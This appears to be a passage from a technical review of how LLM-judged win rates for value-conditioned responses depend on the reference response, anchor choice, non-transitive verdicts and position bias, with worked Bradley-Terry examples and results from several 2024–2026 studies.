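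| Model | All prompts | Both revised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% |

Mistral's rate barely changes because its untrained version revised almost every draft. For Qwen, both methods revised on 158 prompts. If Qwen answered about 490 prompts in total, as Tulu did, then it won about 91% of the comparisons in which the other method left its draft unrevised. Much of its 82.2% thus comes from beating unrevised drafts. For the two Olmo models, the margin of error on the second figure includes 50%, so their results do not establish that training improved the revisions themselves.

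The second column is limited to prompts where the untrained model found fault with its draft, and these prompts may be unusual. The trained models' final responses were also longer, a difference Bell and colleagues examined separately.

Their other rival was Constitutional AI, which they reproduced on Olmo-3-7B only. Constitutional AI trains a fixed set of principles into the model, so it is not obvious whether the model should also see the new principles when it answers. Bell and colleagues tried both. These are the win rates of Reflect-Reasoning:

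| Reference | General principles | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, principles in the system prompt | 77.1% | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| Constitutional AI, no principles in the system prompt | 76.8% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In finance, giving the rival model the principles cut Reflect-Reasoning's win rate by almost 20 points. The 78.8% is therefore largely due to the rival not having seen the rules the judge was using. Only the first row compares two models with the same information, so it is the better guide to the training methods. Putting the general principles in the system prompt made no difference, possibly because Constitutional AI had already trained in much of what they cover, such as friendliness, but Bell and colleagues did not test this.

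A comparison with a rival method also depends on how well the researchers implemented that method. Beating a reproduction of Constitutional AI on one small model is weak evidence of how Constitutional AI would perform when implemented by a laboratory that has refined it for years.

### Another model's response, or a person's

General chat benchmarks often use one outside model as the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) describes how AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model's outputs with those of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 25.0% before the paper's training and 73.1% after it. The 73.1% reflects the original model, the training and the quality of GPT-4's answers. Only the difference between the two scores shows the effect of the training, and the size of that difference depends partly on how strong the reference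 responses are.

The same applies to values. An achievement-conditioned Llama might beat GPT-4 on the promotion dilemma because Llama's default responses already favored career advancement more than GPT-4's did. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare Llama's default responses with the same GPT-4 responses.

A human-written reference raises a different problem, because a model might beat it by caricaturing the value. Suppose a woman who puts her career first writes the reference. She might recommend taking the post but spend half her answer on how to make sure that the father is safe. A model that talks only about advancement would beat her on the expression of achievement. Han and colleagues cite earlier findings that explicit value instructions can make responses less natural and exaggerate the value. If the aim is to answer as such a person would, a win rate near 50% could be better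 than 95%. Even then, a person and a model differ in length, polish and phrasing, any of which could influence the judge.

### Movement towards the people who hold the value

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, raise the same concern about steering in general. Their survey of 70 works on representing diverse human preferences argues that a change away from the default does not show that the model has moved towards the people it is meant to represent. It may have moved towards a stereotype of them. Where there is data on how a group actually answers, they propose a direct check:

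$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

*D* measures the distance between two distributions of answers. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the distribution of the model's answers without conditioning, *P*<sub>s=g</sub> is the distribution of its answers when conditioned on group *g*, and *P*<sub>H</sub><sup>g</sup> is the distribution of the group members' answers. A positive result means that conditioning brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

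Suppose 60% of people who rank achievement highest would recommend the promotion. With two options, the distance can simply be the difference between the shares:

| | Recommends the post | Distance from the group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20% | 0.40 | |
| Mild steering | 70% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |

Strong steering changes the model's advice the most and would probably have the highest win rate for expressing achievement. But it overshoots the group, so the model ends up exactly as far from the group as it was before steering.

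How strongly the objection applies depends on what a study claims. If a researcher claims only that responses express achievement as Schwartz defines it, the definition is the standard and no group's answers are needed. Wu and Bodhwani accept that when the condition names a value or a role, the evidence has to suit that condition. The objection is much stronger against a claim that the model can speak for people who hold the value. For that claim, Wu and Bodhwani also want the effect to persist when the instruction is reworded, and to stay small on questions where the group answers much as everyone else does.

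Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a partly human standard, comparing responses with the user's questionnaire. With their Jensen-Shannon divergence as the distance in the formula, their strongest method gains 0.050 and demographics only 0.004. The conditioned responses therefore moved towards the users' priorities. But a model estimated the values in each response, and the questionnaire records what users care about, not what they would decide. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict users' decisions.

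Kim and colleagues tested their method against survey answers. They built value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from a small part of an opinion survey, then had models predict each group's most common answers. Giving the models the profile along with the group's name raised average accuracy from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, Microsoft's small open model, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4, an open Chinese model. In the steering tests, Phi-4 had been among the hardest models to steer and GLM-4 among the easiest. The comparison is rough because Phi-4 had more room to improve, but it gives no sign that models that are easy to steer are also easy to make accurate.

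### What a gold answer adds

A gold answer, unlike all of these references, only guides the judge. In RefEval, a judging prompt by Shi and colleagues, the judge receives an instruction, two candidate outputs and a good answer from GPT-4o. It chooses the output that follows the instruction better, using the good answer to check facts and to see what a successful response looks like.

Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets for which people had already picked the better output. On average, the judges agreed with the human choice 79.1% of the time with RefEval and 73.7% with the researchers' best prompt without a gold answer. An older prompt that supplied GPT-4o's answer but said little about how to use it reached only 74.0%, so the instructions seem to matter as much as the answer. Weaker judges gained most over a basic prompt. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%,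 while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. The most capable judges improved when people had edited the gold answers.

These figures measure how often the judge correctly picks the output that follows an instruction better. They do not show that the same prompt would help with judging values, where RefEval's advice to discourage content beyond the gold answer could penalise good responses that differ from it. Even with a more accurate judge, a conditioned response's win over the default shows only that it did better than the default.

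However, a gold answer could provide the human standard that Wu and Bodhwani ask for. Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the judge to pick whichever output is more similar to the gold answer, and it agreed with people 77.7% of the time. If the gold answer came from someone who puts achievement first, and the candidates were the default and the conditioned response, the judge would pick the one closer to what that person wrote. The caricature that expresses achievement more strongly than her answer does could then lose. But one person's answer is too small a sample of the people who share her priorities, so a researcher would need answers from many of them.

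## How the reference changes the percentage and the ranking

A researcher choosing between two conditioning methods, A and B, can compare each with the same reference response and see which has the higher win rate. Both percentages depend on how strongly the reference itself expresses the target value. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, shows by how much. It gives each competitor a score *s*, and turns the gap between two scores into the first competitor's chance of winning:

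$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the researcher can set any competitor to zero.

Take a set of dilemmas like the promotion, with achievement as the target value and the default response at 0. Suppose that a response conditioned on benevolence scores −2, a plain value prompt 1, method A 1.5 and method B 2. The win rates are then:

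| Reference response | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on benevolence (−2) | 97.1% | 98.2% | 1.1 points |
| Default (0) | 81.8% | 88.1% | 6.3 points |
| Plain value prompt (1) | 62.2% | 73.1% | 10.9 points |

B scores half a point higher than A in every row, but the difference in their win rates shrinks from 10.9 percentage points to 1.1. A method that already wins nearly every comparison has few left to gain. At a win rate of *p*, a small increase in score raises the win rate by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. An extra 0.1 therefore adds 2.5 percentage points at 50% and about 0.2 at 98%. The difference also shrinks near 0%. Against a reference that scores 5, A would win 2.9% of comparisons and B 4.7%.

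A response conditioned on an opposing value is therefore a poor reference for choosing between two methods that both work.

### Why win rates from different references are not comparable

Suppose one paper reports that A wins 97% of comparisons against benevolence-conditioned responses, and another reports that B wins 88% against default responses. A reader who compares the two numbers would choose A, although B is better.

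If someone has also compared the references with each other, the reader can convert one figure into the other. The model implies that the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the scores:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j$$

B beats the default 88.1% of the time, which puts it 2 above the default. If the plain prompt beats the default 73.1% of the time, it is 1 above the default, so B is 1 above the plain prompt and should beat it 73.1% of the time. This calculation holds only if the model fits and the judge, criterion and prompts are the same in every comparison. The estimate is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. With 100 prompts, one extra win that moves a method from 98% to 99% raises its estimated lead from 3.9 to 4.6, an increase larger than the gap between A and B.

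### How the order can change as well

B leads A in every row of the table. If one score per method described the verdicts fully, only chance could reverse that order, whatever the reference. Real methods are less even. Imagine a method C that scores 4 on dilemmas about work and 0 on dilemmas about family, with half the prompts of each kind, while A scores 1.5 on all of them. C's win rate is the average of its rates on the two halves:

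| Reference response | Method A | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| Default (0) | 82% | 74% |
| Plain value prompt (1) | 62% | 61% |
| Method B (2) | 38% | 50% |

A looks better when the default is the reference, and C looks better when the reference is strong. The judge has made no mistake in either case. The ranking changes because a method scores well against a weak reference by doing something on every prompt, and against a strong one by doing a lot on some prompts. A researcher who reports results against only one reference has chosen which of these to measure, perhaps without noticing.

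### Twenty-two anchors on one benchmark

Most measurements of the problem come from chatbot leaderboards, which compare every model with one outside model, called the anchor. The leaderboard studies described here used general chat prompts and mostly asked which response was better, so applying their results to value judgments is an inference. The arithmetic holds for any criterion, but the effects could be larger or smaller when the criterion is a value such as achievement instead of quality.

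*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, of which 500 are difficult requests in areas such as programming and mathematics and 250 ask for creative writing. Five open models each judged all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, which makes 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each judge's complete set of verdicts, then measured how closely a ranking based on a single anchor reproduced it, using each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor. They also compared the rankings with the human one from Chatbot Arena.

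Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.957, or 5 reversed pairs out of 231. The worst anchor, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, reached 0.818, or 21 reversed pairs.

o3 was also the best-ranked of the 22 models. τ was highest when the anchor ranked in the middle and lowest when it ranked near the top or bottom. With Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, as the anchor, τ was only 0.827. On AlpacaEval, with 11 models, Falcon 40B gave the lowest τ at 0.600, followed by a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo at 0.782. Two models of middling strength tied for the highest at 0.964.

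The reason is the compression described above. In roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts give little information about how the other models rank.

### Informative prompts and sample size

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models receive different verdicts against the anchor. Judges could rate a win or loss as slight or clear, so a slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 45.5% of cases were informative when o3 was the anchor and 61.1% when o3 Mini was, the highest share of any anchor. Anchors with a higher share also gave more accurate rankings, and the share explained about 59% of the variation in τ.

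Uninformative prompts raise the number of prompts a study needs. The researchers used a sign test, which ignores uninformative prompts and checks whether one model has the better verdict on more than half of the others. If that model's true share is *p*, the standard formula for the number of informative prompts is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-\tfrac{1}{2}}\right)^2$$

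The constants correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula reproduces the paper's figures. Dividing *n* by the informative share gives the total:

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
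| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Even with the best anchor, the benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55% share reliably. The sign test needs 1,143 prompts, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each win, needs 930.

The same calculation shows what a reference costs when comparing methods A and B. Assume that there are no ties and that, on any given prompt, the verdict on one method does not affect the verdict on the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B then has the better verdict on 62% of informative prompts whatever the reference, because the reference's score cancels out. The sign test needs about 101 such prompts. What changes is how rare they are:

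| Design | Informative prompts | Total prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both against the benevolence-conditioned response | 4.6% | about 2,200 |
| Both against the default | 25.8% | about 390 |
| Both against the plain value prompt | 44.3% | about 230 |
| A directly against B | 100% | about 100 |

The direct comparison also needs only one verdict per prompt, where the other designs need two.

### The stated gaps and the tables

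Don-Yehiya and colleagues state that a bad anchor can lower τ by up to 0.30 when people provide the standard, and by up to 0.19 when the standard is the judge's own ranking from all pairs. Both numbers match the paper's summary table. The detailed tables, which list all 22 anchors for each judge, give different gaps between the best anchor and the worst:

| Judge | All pairs: summary | All pairs: detailed | People: summary | People: detailed |
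|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.191 | 0.257 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.191 | 0.286 | 0.210 | 0.285 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.305 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.181 | 0.162 |

The 0.30 holds up, but the 0.19 should be 0.29 if the detailed tables are right. The paper does not explain the mismatch. Its claim that the anchor matters about as much as the judge survives either way, since the best and worst judges differ by 0.181 in their agreement with people when they compare all pairs. (The text prints this as 1.81, which is impossible for a difference between two correlations of this size.)

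However, the gap between the best and worst of 22 anchors is a worst case. With DeepSeek-V3, 18 of the anchors fell between 0.87 and 0.96. o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges by both standards, which is firm evidence against using the strongest model. The evidence against weak models is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was a better anchor than average with both GPT-OSS judges, though the judges also ranked the models differently.

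### When a study needs no anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against an outside anchor in two situations. The first is a study of up to three systems, where a researcher can compare every pair. Three systems form three pairs, so this takes three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing each system with an anchor. The second is a study with a natural baseline, such as an existing training method that a new one is meant to improve on. The researcher should compare the new method with the baseline and draw no conclusions about pairs that the judge did not compare.

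The default response is a natural baseline for a study of one conditioning method, and the inverted U is no reason to replace it with a response from a middling model. On a leaderboard, a 95% win rate would mean the reference was a poor anchor, but here it is evidence that conditioning has a large effect.

The advice changes when a researcher wants to know which of A and B is better. With the default, there are three systems and only three pairs, so it is practical to judge them all. Judging A against B directly shows which is better, while their separate win rates over the default are a poor guide. Adding a plain value prompt makes four systems and six pairs. When there are four or more systems and no need for a complete ranking, the paper recommends judging only the pairs of interest and reporting a win rate for each.

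A complete ranking of many systems may still need an anchor. The paper recommends choosing one of middling strength, running a small trial before the full run, and reporting the informative share. In trials with only 10 prompts and at least three models, estimates of that share correlated at 0.86 or more with the full results. Which anchor is middling depends on the systems under test. Among several methods that all raise the expression of achievement, the default is probably the weakest competitor, and a plain value prompt would be closer to the middle.

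### Verdicts that go in a circle

A ranking assumes that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. A judge with several principles can break this rule even when each verdict is reasonable. Suppose three replies to the promotion dilemma rank as follows on three principles, where 1 is best:

| Reply | Support her ambition | Protect the father | Keep the decision in her hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: take the post and hire a carer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
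| Y: ask the employer for a six-month delay | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z: set out both options without advice | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the judge prefers the reply that does better on more principles, X beats Y on ambition and control, Y beats Z on ambition and the father's care, and Z beats X on the father's care and control. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these verdicts, because X's score would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in the eighteenth century.

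The ranking then depends on the reference, and each reply ranks first under one of the three. With X as the reference, Z wins and Y loses. With Y, X wins and Z loses, and with Z, Y wins and X loses. A judge that graded each reply on every principle and added up the grades could not produce this cycle, because any three totals can be put in order or are tied.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo were non-transitive on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its probabilities of preferring one response, counting anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models being compared differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's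 were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of how far apart the models were.

Most of these cases were not cycles. The count includes patterns such as X tying with Y, Y tying with Z, and X beating Z, which can happen when two differences are each too small to notice but add up to a visible one. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's rate for the three similar models falls to 2.9%, or 23 prompts.

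Averaging over all prompts and both orders of each pair removed the cycles, but smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo, as a competitor, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but the judge preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

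Xu, Ruis and colleagues then ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the reference each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, though on average 61% kept their place from one ranking to another. The researchers attribute the changes to non-transitive verdicts, but chance may explain some of them. With 805 prompts, models of similar strength can swap places, especially when a very strong or weak reference pushes their win rates close together. The 20% figure also reflects a strict test, since a single change of place in 20 rankings is enough to fail it.

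### Non-transitivity in close pairs and moral choices

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistency of this kind often does little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, by exactly the difference between the two responses' scores. In the example, reversing a verdict between A and B changes it by 0.5, while reversing one between B and the benevolence-conditioned response changes it by 4. Inconsistent verdicts occur mostly between responses with similar scores, where they are likely under the model anyway.

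Brocai and Becker tested six judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and on 200 graded student essays. True cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge. The common pattern was two ties and one win, which made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two judges' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69).

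This is reassuring for someone ranking a wide range of texts, but less so for a researcher comparing two conditioning methods. The two methods may be a close pair, and there are no easy pairs to offset errors in judging them. The judges also assessed a single, familiar quality, whereas a list of conflicting principles gives a judge more room to decide different pairs for different reasons.

The closest evidence on values comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open models choose repeatedly between pairs of people from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit someone. The model GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. To test whether noise could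 explain such results, the researchers used a rule that every model of the Bradley-Terry type obeys. If *i* beats *j* and *j* beats *k* at least half the time, *i* should beat *k* at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$$

The models broke this rule more often than a single noisy ranking would allow, even when the wording and order of the question did not change. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. On the moral dilemmas, they estimated the effective number of rankings at 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, so the problem depends on the model.

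Cycles may also have sources other than mixed values. The estimate for OLMo 3 7B was 4.9 when it was asked which of two American cities has more people, a question with a correct answer. The models were also choosing whom to sacrifice, not judging which text expresses a value more. Still, the study gives anyone comparing several conditioned responses a reason to check for cycles before trusting a ranking.

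### Round-robin designs and other remedies

The main remedy that Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair. They then find the scores that make the results most likely. If *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of wins of *i* over *j*, the best scores are

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij} \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{s_j-s_i}}$$

In the example with three principles, X, Y and Z would each have one win and one loss, so their scores would be equal. The data still contain the cycle, but no single reference can turn it into a ranking.

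On the 20 models, the round-robin raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, with both figures corrected for response length. It reduced the number of reversed pairs from 17 to 13 out of 190. This gain was small and required about ten times as many comparisons, and the length correction made a larger difference.

SWIM, a version of the full tournament that needs fewer comparisons, pairs models the way a Swiss chess tournament pairs players. It first compares a new model with a random opponent and gives the new model a provisional score. In each later round, it pairs the new model with the one whose score is closest, then updates the scores. With 20 models already ranked, a new model needs 5 opponents instead of 20. SWIM's results matched those of the full tournament almost exactly. It also avoids compressed win rates, since most opponents are of similar strength.

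Changing the judge's instructions helped less. For the three similar models, a checklist of questions about each prompt reduced the non-transitive cases from 68 to 64 of 805. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict raised them to 153, although it made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. Studies of values often ask for such reasoning, as Bell and colleagues do, so they may also get more non-transitive cases. These general-chat experiments did not measure whether that happens, and a clearer criterion than "better" could change the result.

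### Close competitors are the hard case

Researchers usually trust a leaderboard if it agrees with human rankings of many different models. In *The Progress Illusion* (Findings of EMNLP), Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) asked whether that agreement holds for the small differences that researchers report. They recalculated Kendall's τ using only pairs of models whose scores on a benchmark differed by less than a set margin. For the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, τ with Chatbot Arena was 0.869 over all pairs but 0.196 over pairs less than 2 points apart, and 2 points is a typical improvement in recent papers. If ties are set aside, the benchmark put about 93% of all pairs in the same order as humans did, but only 60% of the close pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

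Arena-Hard fell from 0.773 to 0.207 at the same margin. Some decline is inevitable, because close pairs are harder even for an excellent judge, and the human ranking of them is itself uncertain. The result therefore does not show that the judge is at fault, but it does show that a high overall correlation is poor evidence for a two-point gain. Conditioned versions of the same model are likely to be close in general quality, but they may differ widely in the value they express. Whether they count as a close pair therefore depends on the criterion and cannot be determined from a chat benchmark.

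Xu, Gaur and colleagues also examined the reference model, starting with human verdicts. They took 55,000 public votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena and ranked the models by their win rates against one reference at a time. The correlation with the official ranking ranged from 0.40, with a preview version of GPT-4 (AlpacaEval's standard reference), to 0.58, with Claude Instant 1. A single reference can therefore distort a ranking even when people are the judges. However, chance accounts for part of the disagreement, because even the reference with the most votes had only 7,387, or fewer than 120 per opponent on average.

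With human votes, a reference generally gave the most accurate rankings for models close to it in strength. The GPT-4 preview was the worst reference overall but the best for the top quarter of models. This fits the Bradley-Terry arithmetic. With AlpacaEval's model judge, the pattern was less consistent. Across 46 models and 20 references, references from the bottom quarter had the lowest average τ over all pairs (0.705, against 0.742 to 0.752 for the others), but the highest for pairs within 2 points (0.136). That figure is still close to zero, so changing the reference did not make the ranking of close pairs reliable. The researchers concluded that there is no clear rule for choosing a reference.

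WildBench, another chat benchmark, averages results against three reference models of different strength. For pairs of models within 2 points of each other, the average had a τ of 0.455, while the three references used individually had −0.333, 0.000 and −0.429. But by the scores the paper lists, only 11 pairs were that close, and the average put 8 of them in the human order. Using three references also took three times as many comparisons as using one.

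Xu, Gaur and colleagues kept the number of comparisons on AlpacaEval fixed to separate the benefit of varied references from that of extra data. They drew a random reference for each prompt and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. No mixture of strong and weak references consistently beat a single reference, and τ for pairs within 2 points stayed between 0.04 and 0.08. Extra references can still be useful for testing conditioning methods, because win rates against a default response and against a plain value prompt measure different things. For this purpose, it makes more sense to report the win rates separately than to average them.

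## The order in which the responses are shown

In pairwise comparisons, judges can show position bias, which means favoring a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Some judges favor the first response (primacy) and others the second (recency). Suppose a judge sees the achievement-conditioned answer to the promotion dilemma as response A and the default answer as response B, and picks A. If the researcher swaps the answers and the judge picks A again, it has chosen each answer once, apparently because that answer came first.

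To measure the bias, researchers show the judge every pair in both orders. The flip rate, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the "conflict rate", is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, including changes from a winner to a tie. The share of pairs on which it stays the same is the judge's position consistency.

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the order. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word, small differences in how the servers process a request can change the output. Researchers measure this variation by running the same prompt several times in the same order. A judge can show no such variation and still depend entirely on the order. For example, a judge that always answers "A" will choose the other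 response whenever the two swap places.

### Four win rates from one set of verdicts

Suppose a judge compares 100 conditioned responses with their default responses. It decides 60 pairs on content, 45 of them for the conditioned response, and gives the other 40 to whichever response comes first. The researcher could report any of these win rates:

| Rule | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned response always first | (45 + 40) / 100 | 85% |
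| Conditioned response always second | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Both orders, averaged | (85% + 45%) / 2 | 65% |
| Both orders, inconsistent pairs dropped | 45 / 60 | 75% |

The first two rules give one side the full benefit of the judge's position preference. If the judge had decided the other 40 pairs on content, the win rate would have fallen between the results of these two rules, 45% and 85%.

Averaging assumes that the 40 pairs would have split evenly. Dropping them gives an estimated win rate of 75%, but only for the pairs that the judge can decide. That rate holds for all 100 pairs only if the other 40 would also have split three to one, which is doubtful because the pairs a judge cannot decide are probably closer.

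One common alternative is to count each inconsistent pair as a tie, worth half a win, which also gives 65% here. The result differs from averaging when the judge picks the conditioned response in one order and declares a tie in the other, which averaging counts as three quarters of a win instead of half. Another common rule is to show each pair once, in a random order, which halves the number of judgments. The expected win rate is again 65%, but chance decides the 40 order-dependent verdicts, which adds a standard deviation of about 3 points.

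The rule can also affect whether one method looks better than another. If a second method wins 65 pairs and loses 35, all because of the responses' content, averaging puts both methods at 65%, while dropping inconsistent pairs puts the first method ahead by 75% to 65%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only "a win rate of 75%", but they can judge for themselves if it gives the win rate in each order and the number of flips.

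*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (Huang and Galatolo, 2026) compares versions of a small model, trained on human preferences in several ways, on 500 prompts. A version wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and inconsistent pairs count as ties. When a model trained with a standard preference-training method was compared with the model it started from, the larger of the two judges returned 26.6% wins, 55.0% ties and 18.4% losses. The win rate is 54.1% if ties count as half a win and 59.1% if they are left out. Across all comparisons and both judges, ties made up between 32% and 61% of the results. The paper doesn't separate ties that the judge declared from pairs where its verdict changed with the order.

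### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024; a different team from RefEval's) is the most detailed study of position bias. It tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. Each pair compared a response with a fixed reference, which was the open model Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human solution on DevBench. Each judge gave 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench, where it had to pick a winner, and 2,240 on DevBench, where it could declare a tie.

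They first checked that the verdicts were stable by having each judge give three verdicts per prompt, at temperature 1, on a sample of prompts. Repetition stability is the average share of verdicts that matched the judge's most frequent choice. Most judges scored above 0.85, though a judge choosing at random between two options would average 0.75 over three trials. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 0.95 on both benchmarks, so chance cannot explain most of the changes in their verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped.

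Shi and colleagues also introduced a measure of the bias's direction, called preference fairness. Their formula simplifies to

$$PF = \frac{r - p}{n}$$

where *r* is the number of inconsistent pairs that lean towards the second response, *p* the number that lean towards the first, and *n* the number of all pairs. In the example above, consistency is 0.60 and preference fairness is −0.40. These are the results for some of the judges:

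| Judge | MT-Bench: consistency | MT-Bench: fairness | DevBench: consistency | DevBench: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

On MT-Bench, where every flip goes fully one way or the other, the fairness score is also the gap between the two single-order win rates. The flip rate alone doesn't show this gap. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of pairs, but its flips in opposite directions almost cancelled out, so always showing the tested model first would have changed that model's win rate by only 2 points. With Claude 3 Sonnet, it would have lowered the win rate by 32 points.

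The direction of the bias also varied between benchmarks for the same judge. GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second response on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second response on DevBench. Researchers therefore can't use a check on general chat or code to predict which way a judge will lean when it compares responses that express achievement as a value.

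Position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the responses, but little on their length. Shi and colleagues measured the quality difference by how far each model's win rate against the reference was from 50%, counting inconsistent pairs as half a win. Judges were most consistent when the win rate was far from 50% and least consistent when it was close to 50%.

Part of this relationship follows from the arithmetic. Each inconsistent pair pulls the win rate towards 50%, so its distance from 50% cannot exceed half the consistency rate. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the distance is at most 30 points, however different the responses are. A better test would take the quality difference from another source, such as human ratings. Shi and colleagues offer some support of this kind by comparing the judges with each other. On more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons,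 at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict, and position bias was more common on the comparisons where the judges disagreed.

### Order effects and reruns in 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 17 newer judges at temperature 0 in March and April 2026. They measured reruns and order swaps on the same items from MT-Bench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the harder set, with 350 items on which one response is objectively correct. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench.

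Their data also allow a rough estimate of how many flips would have happened without any swap. They report how often a single run matches the judge's majority verdict over several runs. If a run departs from that verdict with probability *e*, two independent runs disagree with probability of about 2*e*(1 − *e*). The "reruns" columns give this estimate, which assumes that the variation is spread evenly over the pairs:

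| Judge | MT-Bench: reruns | MT-Bench: swaps | JudgeBench: reruns | JudgeBench: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0% | 18.9% | 2.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.9% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4% | 7.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

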